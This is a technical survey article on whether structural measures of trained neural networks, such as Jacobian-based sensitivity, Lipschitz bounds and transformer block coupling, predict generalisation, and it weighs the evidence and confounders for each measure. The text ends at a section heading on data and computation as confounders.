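# Correlation between structural measures of trained networks and generalisation: the evidence and its limits

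## What is being correlated with what?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network's answers on a set of examples are close to the right ones. Generalisation is how well the network performs on cases outside that set, which are the cases people want it for. For more than a decade, researchers have looked for measures of trained networks that correlate with good generalisation, such as the size of the weights or how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input. They calculate the measure for many networks, test how well each one generalises, and report how strongly the two are correlated.

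Much of this work began with image classification. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, holds 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (aeroplanes, frogs, trucks and so on). Researchers train a network on most of the images and hold back the rest. The training error is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the same share among the images held back. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the quantity behind the test error: the true risk, the probability that a classifier mislabels a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody knows the source exactly, so the test error serves as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the difference:

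generalisation gap = test error − training error

### Why size does not explain the gap

Classical learning theory ties the generalisation gap to capacity, the richness of the whole set of functions that an architecture can express. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, training error is a reliable guide to true risk across the whole set only if the set's capacity is finite, and the guarantee weakens as capacity grows. Capacity increases with the number of weights, so on this account a very large network's perfect fit to its training data gives little assurance that it will generalise.

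Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that account in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. Random labels have nothing to do with the images, so a network can't learn anything from them that carries over to new cases. A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, which is chance level for ten classes. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 points to about 90, even though the architecture, number of weights and training procedure were the same in both runs.

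Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning. When the team randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks still learned from the remaining signal while memorising the random labels.

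A quantity that depends only on the architecture has the same value for both Inception networks, so it cannot explain the 76-point difference between their generalisation gaps. This rules out the parameter count and the classical capacity measures as explanations. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Because these networks fit random labels perfectly, the measure takes its maximum value, and the resulting bound on test error is true but uninformative. Methods for discouraging overfitting do not provide the explanation either. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised quite well without them.

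Network size also misleads because test error can keep falling as a network grows. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, added units to networks with a single hidden layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although by the classical account it should have risen, since the extra units could not improve the fit. The same happened on CIFAR-10, and mixing in five percent random labels produced no significant overfitting. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared 2,160 networks that had all reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Very few of the large ones overfitted, and the one that generalised best had the maximum number of parameters. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization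 Measures and Where to Find Them*, found that parameter count correlates negatively with the generalisation gap. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro guessed that training steers towards solutions that are simple in some other sense, perhaps in the size of their weights, and much of the search for measures follows from that guess.

Not everyone finds these results puzzling. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a 150th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher terms also fits pure noise perfectly and also does well on structured data. Older theory covers such cases, in Wilson's view, provided one uses bounds that depend on the particular model found and not on everything the class could express. One of them runs as follows. Fix a weighting P over all possible models h before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the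 draw of n training examples,

true risk ≤ training error + √[ (log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n ]

A model with a large weight P(h) gets a good guarantee however big its class is. One can choose P to give large weights to models that compress to a small file, and Wilson cites work that obtains informative bounds this way for models with billions of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues are more sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of individual models. They argue that no theorem connects properties such as a low norm to generalisation, and that these explanations use the word "simplicity" where earlier ones used a theorem.

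The disagreement has limited bearing here because Wilson's guarantee depends on a weighting fixed in advance. It does not automatically apply to a small value measured on a finished network. Theorists have proved bounds for some of the measures in use, but Jiang and colleagues judged in 2019 that almost all existing bounds were too loose to be informative about practical networks. For most measures, then, the evidence of a link with generalisation is correlational.

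### Numbers taken from a trained network

The two Inception networks ended up with different weights, and any difference between them must appear in those weights or in the behaviour of the function they define. A structural measure is a number computed from a trained network's weights, internal activations or derivatives. Researchers call it a complexity measure when they expect a lower value to go with a smaller generalisation gap.

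Several measures use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. If raising the second input by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.03, the entry for that pair is 3. Because a network is nonlinear, its Jacobian generally differs from one input vector to another, and each Jacobian describes the network only for small changes around that vector.

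The singular value decomposition breaks a large matrix, which is hard to read directly, into parts that act independently. In two dimensions, all input changes of a fixed small size form a circle around the current input, and the matrix turns this circle into an ellipse. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches the circle along the axes of the ellipse. The output singular vectors are the directions of those axes, and the input singular vectors are the directions that the matrix maps onto them. The main singular vectors are those with the largest singular values, along which the matrix acts most strongly.

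The measures fall into a few families. Sensitivity measures give the size of the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its input; Novak and colleagues average it over test images. Alignment measures compare layers with one another. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the Jacobians of a language model's successive blocks have the same main singular vectors. Norm-based measures add up the size of the weights, or the distance they have moved from their starting values. Sharpness is how much the training loss (the error score that training minimises) rises when the weights are changed slightly. Weight spectra are the distributions of squared singular values of the weight matrices. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (Yang, Theisen and colleagues, 2022)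 favours them for language models, partly because they can be computed without any data.

### Three targets

So much for one side of the correlation. On the other side the literature uses three different quantities, often under the single word "generalisation": the generalisation gap, the test accuracy (100% minus the test error), and, for language models, the benchmark score, which is accuracy on a public set of questions. They can disagree. Here are two invented language models, with an imaginary clean test set for both:

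| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 30% | 10% |
| Test error | 34% | 22% |
| Generalisation gap | 4 points | 12 points |
| Test accuracy | 66% | 78% |
| Benchmark score | 71% | 69% |

Network A has the smaller gap, because it does almost as badly on its training data as on new data. Network B is clearly more accurate on new data, but A scores slightly higher on the benchmark. Suppose this is because A's training text happened to include questions very similar to the benchmark's. A structural measure that ranked networks perfectly by gap would rank A first, even though it is the worse network.

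Yang and colleagues point out that test error is training error plus the gap, so a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test error if its training error is higher. In their experiments with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, ranking the models by gap often gave the reverse of their ranking by test error. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that, for image classifiers tested on degraded pictures, choosing the run with the smallest gap can mean choosing one that is less accurate on both the original and the degraded images.

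The problem disappears when every network has zero training error, because the gap then equals the test error. Jiang and colleagues came close to this by training each of their image classifiers until its training loss reached the same low threshold. But large language models often finish training with a training loss well above zero, as Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. A measure's correlation with the gap among small image classifiers is therefore not evidence that it predicts accuracy among language models.

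Nobody can be sure that benchmark questions are new to the model being tested. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public data, for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in the harder CodeForces set. Standard filters for removing test questions caught few of them. When the team trained models on such duplicates of half a benchmark, scores on the other half rose by up to 22 points in controlled runs, and by 10 to 11 points on one reasoning benchmark when the duplicates were about as rare as in real training data. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. By their account, no one has yet evaluated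 a large language model with a strict, verified separation of training and test material. The correlation with generalisation that Aubry and colleagues report for language models is a correlation with a score on six public benchmarks, and part of any difference in that score may come from what the training data contained.

### Measuring the agreement

Two statistics recur. The first, R-squared, comes from plotting each network as a point, with the structural measure on one axis and the target on the other, and fitting a straight line. It is the share of the variation in the target that the line accounts for, from 0 to 1. Aubry and colleagues report 0.8 for their alignment measure and benchmark scores, so the line accounts for four fifths of the variation in scores among their models. R-squared doesn't show whether the line rises or falls.

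Kendall's tau uses only the order of the networks. Take every possible pair. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the higher target, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Then

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

It runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. With four invented networks:

| Network | Measure | Gap (points) |
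|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 9 |

The four networks form six pairs. In five of them, the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap. The exception is networks 2 and 3, where network 3 has the higher measure but the smaller gap. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, and R-squared is about 0.70. If network 4 had a gap of 30 points instead of 9, R-squared would drop to 0.63, but tau would not change because the order would be the same. A tau can also sound weaker than it is. With no ties, a tau of 0.4 means that the measure and the gap give the same order in 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

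Neither statistic shows why the two quantities agree. They may agree because both depend on hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training. Jiang and colleagues varied seven of them: batch size (the number of examples per training step), learning rate (the size of each step), depth, width, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the choice of optimiser. Suppose a higher learning rate lowers some measure and separately shrinks the gap. Among networks trained at many learning rates, the measure and the gap will then rise and fall together, even if lowering the measure by other means would not change the gap. The learning rate is then a confounder, a factor that influences both quantities and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. Researchers who train a set of networks for the purpose can hold the learning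 rate fixed and measure the correlation again. Public language models differ from one another in size, training data and training method, and any of these could be the confounder.

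## Do networks that react less to small input changes generalise better?

Novak and colleagues compared networks that differed in one setting, and also networks that differed in many. They reasoned that a small change to a natural image doesn't change its correct label, since a slightly altered picture of a frog still shows a frog. A network whose answers barely change when the image changes slightly should therefore classify new images more accurately.

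### The Jacobian norm

An image classifier first calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Novak and colleagues take the Jacobian J of these probabilities, with an entry J_ij for each class i and pixel value j. The Frobenius norm reduces the matrix to one number:

‖J‖ = √( Σ_ij J_ij² )

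The Jacobian norm of a network is the average of ‖J‖ over the test images. It can be calculated without labels, whereas the input-gradient norm, which Nakai and colleagues include among their candidates for choosing models, requires them because it is computed from the loss.

The norm measures the effect of random noise. Add to every pixel value an independent random amount Δ_j, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance ε. The probability of class i then changes by about Σ_j J_ij Δ_j, and the squared size of the whole change is

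Σ_i ( Σ_j J_ij Δ_j )² = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k J_ij J_ik Δ_j Δ_k

Now average over the noise. If j and k are different pixels, the product Δ_j Δ_k averages to zero, because the two amounts are independent. If they are the same pixel, it averages to ε. Only the squared entries remain:

expected squared change ≈ ε Σ_ij J_ij² = ε ‖J‖²

The typical (root-mean-square) change in the output is therefore the standard deviation of the noise times the norm. In an invented network with two input pixels and two classes, the probability of class 1 rises by 0.3 per unit of the first pixel and falls by 0.4 per unit of the second, and the probability of class 2 changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The squares of these four rates add up to 0.5, so the norm is about 0.71, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically changes the output by about 0.007.

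Novak and colleagues also counted how often the function bends. A ReLU, the most common type of unit, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the logits are a linear function of the image. When a unit switches, the network enters a different linear region. The team counted these transitions while sliding each test image sideways in small steps until it returned to its starting position. The Jacobian norm corresponds roughly to the function's slope near the data, and the number of transitions to its curvature.

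### Tests on fully connected networks

All the networks in the study were fully connected: each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. In the main experiment, the team trained 335,671 of them with randomly drawn hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks were 1 to 65,536 units wide and 2 to 65 layers deep, and the team used five optimisers and five types of unit. A smaller experiment extended the comparison to MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Except in the tests of data augmentation, the team kept only networks that classified all their training images correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. Differences in how well the networks fitted the training data therefore can't account for most of the results.

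They first looked at how sensitivity varies within a single network. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and measured its sensitivity along closed loops through the space of possible images. On loops that passed through three training images, both measures dropped sharply near those images and were higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. On random loops, which do not pass near real images, sensitivity stayed high and even. Comparing networks therefore requires specifying where sensitivity is measured, and the rest of the study measures it around test images.

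Next came pairs of networks that shared every setting but one. In each case the change that reduced the generalisation gap also reduced the Jacobian norm:

| Change | Gap | Jacobian norm | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels instead of random ones | Smaller | Lower | Fewer |
| Data augmentation (shifted and mirrored copies of the images) | Smaller | Lower | Fewer |
| ReLU units instead of HardSigmoid units, whose output levels off | Smaller | Lower | Fewer |
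| Small batches instead of the full training set at each step | Smaller | Lower | No clear agreement |

Pairing removes width, depth and the other shared settings as confounders, but the setting that changes may still affect both sensitivity and generalisation. Random labels force a network to give different answers to similar images, which raises sensitivity, and they also leave it nothing general to learn. Augmentation directly trains a network to give the same answer to shifted images. The batch-size comparison also changed the optimiser, because the full-batch runs used L-BFGS and the small-batch runs did not. Testing whether lower sensitivity itself improves generalisation would require changing it directly, for instance by penalising the Jacobian during training.

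The team then compared networks across all hyperparameters together. The Jacobian norm rose with the generalisation gap on all four datasets. The team calls this relationship strong, but shows it in scatter plots without a correlation coefficient. The number of transitions did not generally correlate with the gap in this comparison, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

The relationship was less consistent for individual test images. Images with the very highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones. A low norm at one image therefore does not guarantee that the network classifies it correctly.

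### Sensitivity or confidence?

The softmax explains those misclassified images, and it also raises a doubt about the whole measure. With two classes, the probability p of one class depends only on the difference d between the two logits, and the chain rule gives

change in p per unit of input = p(1 − p) × change in d per unit of input

Suppose the logits of two networks react equally strongly to small changes in the image, but one network gives its answer a probability of 60% and the other 99%. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so the second network's Jacobian norm is about 24 times lower. A low Jacobian norm may therefore partly reflect confidence rather than stability.

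Novak and colleagues' own account of the measure points the same way. They relate it to the cross-entropy loss, l = −log p, where p is now the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They assume that all logits are about equally sensitive at all images, and write M for the average squared size of one logit's derivatives. For n classes, the part of the Jacobian that belongs to the correct class then has a norm between roughly

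√(nM/(n − 1)) · p(1 − p) and √(2M) · p(1 − p)

With ten classes, the upper limit is only 1.34 times the lower one. Since M is a constant here, all the variation from one image to the next comes from p(1 − p). The norm is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the network is confidently right or confidently wrong. Measurements on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images followed this curve closely.

This derivation concerns single images, and M can differ between networks, so it doesn't show that confidence explains the correlation across networks. But Novak and colleagues also report, without showing the data, that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well than the Jacobian of the probabilities, as one would expect if confidence accounted for much of the correlation. A network that is unsure about many test images gets a high average norm and probably also makes more mistakes.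 The measure would still be useful for spotting such networks without labels, though for a different reason from the one that motivated it. Confidence probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because the number of transitions doesn't depend on the softmax. That number was also lower near training images and in most of the better-generalising networks in the paired comparisons.

### Convolutional networks

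Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, raised the confidence objection explicitly and moved the measurement to before the softmax. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each test image, record the change ε_k in each of the K logits, and calculate

S = variance of (ε_1 + … + ε_K) / K

They trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images at the time, including versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. Most runs used only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, because reaching near-zero training loss on the full set takes a lot of computation. They found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithm of the sensitivity S and the logarithm of the test loss. This is Pearson's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and whose square is the R-squared of a straight-line fit. Dropout, max-pooling and batch normalisation, which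 rescales the signals inside a network, lowered both S and the test loss. A convolutional network also had lower S and lower test loss than a fully connected one with the same 450,000 weights.

They offer a derivation for the link. The expected squared error of a classifier splits into a bias, a variance and the noise in the labels. The variance is the amount by which predictions for the same image differ between networks trained from different random starting weights. If the training loss is near zero, they argue, the bias is small and the variance dominates. If one also treats the weights as independent random numbers with mean zero, the variance is proportional to S, which gives

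test loss ≈ √( ½ · (K − 1)/K · S · σ_x² / σ_noise² )

where σ_x² is the average squared pixel value and σ_noise² the variance of the added noise. They call the approximation crude, and the fit was poorer for ResNets trained on few images.

The correlation was also weaker for more accurate networks. For VGG and ResNet models with test accuracies of up to 87% on CIFAR-10, Forouzesh and colleagues report these correlations with the test loss:

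| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Jacobian norm after the softmax | 0.12 |
| Jacobian norm before the softmax | 0.41 |
| S, before the softmax | 0.65 |

Novak and colleagues found the opposite, that the Jacobian after the softmax did better. The two teams used different architectures and predicted different quantities. Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, for which the Jacobian after the softmax is misleadingly low.

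Confidence also affects S when it is measured on the logits. Dividing all logits by the same number greater than one leaves every prediction unchanged, but it lowers S and, in overconfident networks, the test loss. Forouzesh and colleagues measured the effect of confidence in small networks trained on part of MNIST. Before any adjustment, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the classification error, so the less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by one constant to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. The correlation between S and the classification error became 0.09, so S was practically unrelated to how many mistakes these networks made.

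The definition of S is a reason for caution, because S is based on the average logit. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this average but leaves all the probabilities as they were. A disturbance that raises one logit and lowers another equally can change the predicted class without changing S. S presumably works as a sign of how strongly a network amplifies noise in general. Forouzesh and colleagues also found that S measured *before* training tracked the test loss after training, in networks with standard normal starting weights and no regularisation. Since an untrained network has learned nothing, S can only reflect the architecture here. It can therefore be used to compare architectures without training them, but architecture could also be producing much of the correlation among trained networks. Forouzesh and colleagues say that their results do not establish a causal relation.

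### The worst case

The Jacobian norm and S are averages, whereas the Lipschitz constant measures the worst case. It is the smallest number C such that the output never changes by more than C times the change in the input, and it equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian at any possible input. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the largest singular value found on the training images. The upper bound is the product of the largest amplifications that each layer could produce by itself.

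For ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh also studied a toy problem with two input dimensions, where they could search the whole input space. There the lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the estimated true value was 144. They conclude that the lower bound is the informative one.

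Both bounds grew during training, the lower one by a factor of 63 in a fully connected network with 256 units per layer. An untrained network is thus far less sensitive than a trained one, although it classifies no better than chance. Khromov and Singh note that a function with a constant near zero would be useless, because it would give nearly the same answer to every input. Low sensitivity can be a good sign only among networks that have already fitted their training data.

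Among such networks, the worst-case measures follow test error in a pattern called double descent. As a network grows, its test error can rise to a peak near the size at which it just fits all the training data, and then fall again. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports that both Lipschitz bounds peak near the same size, in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and in ResNets on CIFAR-10. However, the distance of the weights from their starting values follows the same curve, so the pattern is not specific to input sensitivity.

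### Transformers and text

Researchers have to decide what counts as a small change to text, because words can't be varied slightly the way pixel values can. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, tried two definitions on SST, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In the first test, they replaced each word in turn with random words and counted how often the predicted label changed. In the second, they added Gaussian noise to the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. They ran both tests on Transformers, LSTMs (an older type of network for text) and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model.

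Sensitivity to word replacement correlated with the generalisation gap, but sensitivity to noise on the embeddings, which is more like the Jacobian norm, did not. RoBERTa had lower sensitivity and higher test accuracy than the models trained from scratch, but it had also seen far more text, which could explain both.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) altered one part of the input at a time, either a patch of an image or a piece of a word. Transformers changed their predictions less often than convolutional and several other networks did, on both images and text. They were also more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images, though this is evidence of robustness to damaged inputs rather than accuracy on clean ones. A second experiment, closer to ordinary generalisation, used a modular-arithmetic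 task in which a Transformer's test accuracy jumps long after its training accuracy has stopped improving. The Transformer's sensitivity was already falling while its training loss was flat.

Whether low sensitivity helps depends on the task. The parity function tests whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a correct network must be as sensitive as possible. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trained Transformers on part of the input-output table of random functions of ten bits. The networks filled in the missing entries with wrong answers that made the functions less sensitive than the real ones, and this effect was stronger when they had seen fewer examples.

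In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Köver and colleagues (2026) prove that some highly sensitive functions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights, and infer that Transformers are very unlikely to generalise towards them. Their theory predicts that Transformers cannot learn a function that returns the first bit, but at practical input lengths Transformers do learn it. Novak and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own result, noting that robustness is reasonable to expect in image classification but perhaps not in weather forecasting.

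Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025) ran the most direct test for language modelling in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained Transformers while keeping an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant below a chosen value. With the bound under 10, a model with 145 million weights reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. With current methods, a tight limit on worst-case sensitivity evidently greatly reduces accuracy. But given how loose such upper bounds were for ResNet50, we can infer very little from 10^264 about how sensitive the model really is.

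### Sensitive in which directions?

A single norm also hides how sensitivity is distributed over the possible input changes. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, measured this with the effective rank of the Jacobian. From its singular values σ they calculate

effective rank = (Σσ)² / Σσ²

which is 1 if the network reacts to a single direction and k if it reacts equally to k directions. Across 26 pretrained image models, the effective rank had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on a task that requires matching images by which shape is in which position. On this task it helped to be sensitive in many directions. The evidence is thinner than the coefficient suggests, since only five of the 26 models scored above the 25% expected from guessing. Chung and Kim also found a correlation of 0.69 on photographs, among 13 versions of the image-and-text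 model CLIP, and they caution against using effective rank as a universal measure of quality.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) measures how far a training image can be moved along each singular vector before the predicted class changes. In a small MNIST network, training lengthened these distances along directions with low singular values and shortened them along the few with high ones. A network can thus come to react less to most input changes and more to the few that separate the classes. An average over all directions would obscure this difference.

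Over ten passes through the training data, the average distance and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.99, but any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly. The distances were therefore also changed on purpose. Training a network to classify altered copies of its images correctly raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0%, and training it to misclassify them confidently lowered it to 75.2%. Both results fit the theory, but the first procedure is a form of data augmentation and the second teaches the network wrong answers, so either could have changed accuracy for reasons other than the distances.

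## Do language models whose layers act in similar directions score higher?

The measures in the last section mostly treat a network as one function, but a language model consists of dozens of similar layers, called blocks, each with its own Jacobian. Aubry and colleagues compared these Jacobians within each of more than 30 public language models. Models whose blocks act in similar directions, a property they call transformer block coupling, had higher benchmark scores, and the correlation was strong. But the models also differ in their training data and amount of training, and nobody seems to have tested whether coupling still predicts the score after allowing for those differences.

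### From blocks to one number

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one by a vector. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token and Llama-2 70B uses 8,192. Each block calculates a correction f from the current vectors and adds it:

x_new = x_old + f(x_old)

The term x_old, which passes through unchanged, is the skip connection. Aubry and colleagues take the Jacobian J of f alone. Including the skip connection would add the same identity matrix to every block's Jacobian and make the blocks look more alike than they are. Blocks also pass information between tokens, so there is a separate Jacobian for each pair of tokens. The correlation with benchmark scores uses the Jacobians that describe how a token's vector affects itself.

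Two blocks are coupled if their Jacobians have the same main singular vectors. To check this, decompose both:

J = U S Vᵀ and J′ = U′ S′ V′ᵀ

The columns of V are the input singular vectors, the columns of U are the output singular vectors, and S has the singular values on its diagonal. Then describe the first block in terms of the second block's directions:

A = U′ᵀ J V′

The entry in row i and column j of A gives the change in the first block's correction along the second block's i-th output direction, per unit of change along the second block's j-th input direction. If the two blocks share their singular vectors, A is equal to S. Aubry and colleagues therefore use the difference between A and S as a measure of mismatch. They keep only the K largest singular values, s₁ to s_K, and calculate

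mis-coupling = ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K)

coupling = 1 − mis-coupling

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. A model's coupling is the average over pairs of blocks and over many prompts.

Take an invented block with only two dimensions and J = diag(3, 1). It multiplies changes along its first axis by 3 and changes along its second axis by 1, so the singular values add up to 4. Its coupling with another block depends on the other block's singular vectors:

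| Singular vectors of the other block | A | ‖A − S‖ | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3, 0 / 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | 2, −1 / −1, 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same two axes in reverse order | 1, 0 / 0, 3 | 2.83 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the other block acts most strongly along the axis where the first block acts least. Coupling is high only when blocks act along the same directions and act most strongly along the same ones.

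The formula can give a model a higher coupling just because its blocks spread their effect evenly over many directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated sets of directions are almost perpendicular, so A is close to zero and the mis-coupling is close to ‖S‖ / (s₁ + … + s_K). With ten equal singular values, this is 1/√10, so two unrelated blocks have a coupling of about 0.68. If one singular value dominates, their coupling is close to 0. Recalculating each model's coupling with random singular vectors would show how much of it comes from real alignment.

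### The correlation with benchmark scores

The scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging Face, which averaged six tests of skills such as school mathematics, answering science questions and completing sentences. They range from 28.5 for the smallest GPT-2 to 68.4 for Qwen2 7B. A straight line fitted to coupling and score has an R-squared of 0.8. The p-value, the probability of a fit at least this close if the two quantities were unrelated, is about one in a billion. These two figures imply that the line was fitted to about 25 models, so it presumably leaves out the fine-tuned ones, which developers had trained further for purposes such as following instructions or writing code.

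Coupling fitted the scores more closely than the number of parameters, number of blocks or length of the token vectors did. The relationship held across different choices of K. Another version of the paper counts only the off-diagonal entries of A as mismatch and reports an R-squared of 0.75, so the result does not depend on one formula.

Untrained models show almost no alignment between different blocks, so coupling develops during training and isn't produced by the architecture alone. Aubry and colleagues tracked it in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). In the versions with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, coupling started low and rose throughout training, becoming strongest between neighbouring blocks. Accuracy rose at a similar rate over the same period, but as with the small MNIST network in the last section, two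 quantities rising together during training is only weak evidence of a link.

### Why coupling might help

Aubry and colleagues suggest that a coupled network does something simpler than its size implies, and that simpler networks generalise better. Suppose that every block has the same singular vectors, with matching input and output vectors, and that each one adds a fraction s of the token's component along a shared direction. After l blocks, that component has grown by a factor of

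(1 + s)^l

With s = 0.1, ten blocks multiply it by about 2.6. The model then keeps repeating one operation, and the token's vector moves along a fairly simple path.

The paths in real models partly fit this picture. In most of the trained models, the token vectors grew roughly exponentially from block to block. The paths were also straighter than in untrained models, averaging 4.25 compared with 6.54 on a scale where 1 is a perfectly straight line and higher values mean more bending.

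The link between simple paths and better generalisation is less certain. Aubry and colleagues support it with theoretical bounds that favour simpler models and with the correlation between the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap. But they do not derive a bound that contains coupling, and the Jacobian norm measures sensitivity, not coupling. Doubling every entry of a block's Jacobian doubles its norm but leaves its coupling unchanged, because A, S and the sum of the singular values all double. A network can therefore be both highly coupled and highly sensitive. Aubry and colleagues also infer that stronger coupling makes training progressively harder, because the signals that training uses to adjust the weights then grow or shrink exponentially across the blocks.

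### Alignment in residual networks

The idea came from earlier work on image classifiers. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) trained 16-block ResNets, which also have skip connections, on five image datasets. They compared the blocks' Jacobians, again without the skip connection. The blocks' main singular vectors were unrelated before training and became aligned during it.

The blocks' strength followed a regular pattern as well. Once alignment had set in, the largest singular value of the i-th block was close to 1/i. The component along the shared direction is then multiplied block by block, and after k − 1 blocks the total factor is

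(1 + 1/1)(1 + 1/2)(1 + 1/3) … (1 + 1/(k − 1)) = 2 · 3/2 · 4/3 · … · k/(k − 1) = k

An image's representation grows by the same amount at every block, so it moves through the network in equal steps along a line. Language models lack this consistent pattern of singular values, which is why their token vectors can grow exponentially.

Li and Papyan also changed the networks to see what alignment depends on. Alignment disappeared when they removed the skip connections. It became stronger with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, presumably because each block then has to work even when a neighbouring block is skipped.

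Li and Papyan report that residual alignment consistently occurs in networks that generalise well, but this does not show that it distinguishes good networks from bad ones. The networks in which they studied it had test accuracies from 99.6% on MNIST down to 30.4% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is a much harder task, and 30.4% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, but a network with aligned layers can evidently still get most test images wrong. A large weight decay also strengthened alignment, and Li and Papyan say only that it did not harm test accuracy. If alignment itself improved generalisation, one might expect test accuracy to rise.

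They offer another, theoretical reason why alignment might accompany good performance. In a simplified problem with two classes, an optimiser freely chooses each block's Jacobian to minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the Jacobians, much like weight decay. They prove that one of the best possible solutions has all blocks acting along a single shared direction.

Blocks can produce a confident answer with the smallest penalty by acting in the same direction. For example, suppose that the classifier's answer depends on one direction, and that the penalty allows each of two blocks to increase the component along any single direction by half. If both blocks amplify the direction that the classifier uses, the signal grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If one of them amplifies a perpendicular direction instead, the signal grows by a factor of only 1.5 for the same penalty.

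This proof does not involve test data. In the simplified problem, alignment results from fitting the training data well while keeping the blocks small, whether or not the solution generalises. If something similar happens in language models, coupling could be a sign of thorough training. It would then correlate with benchmark scores because thoroughly trained models also score higher.

### Data and computation as confounders

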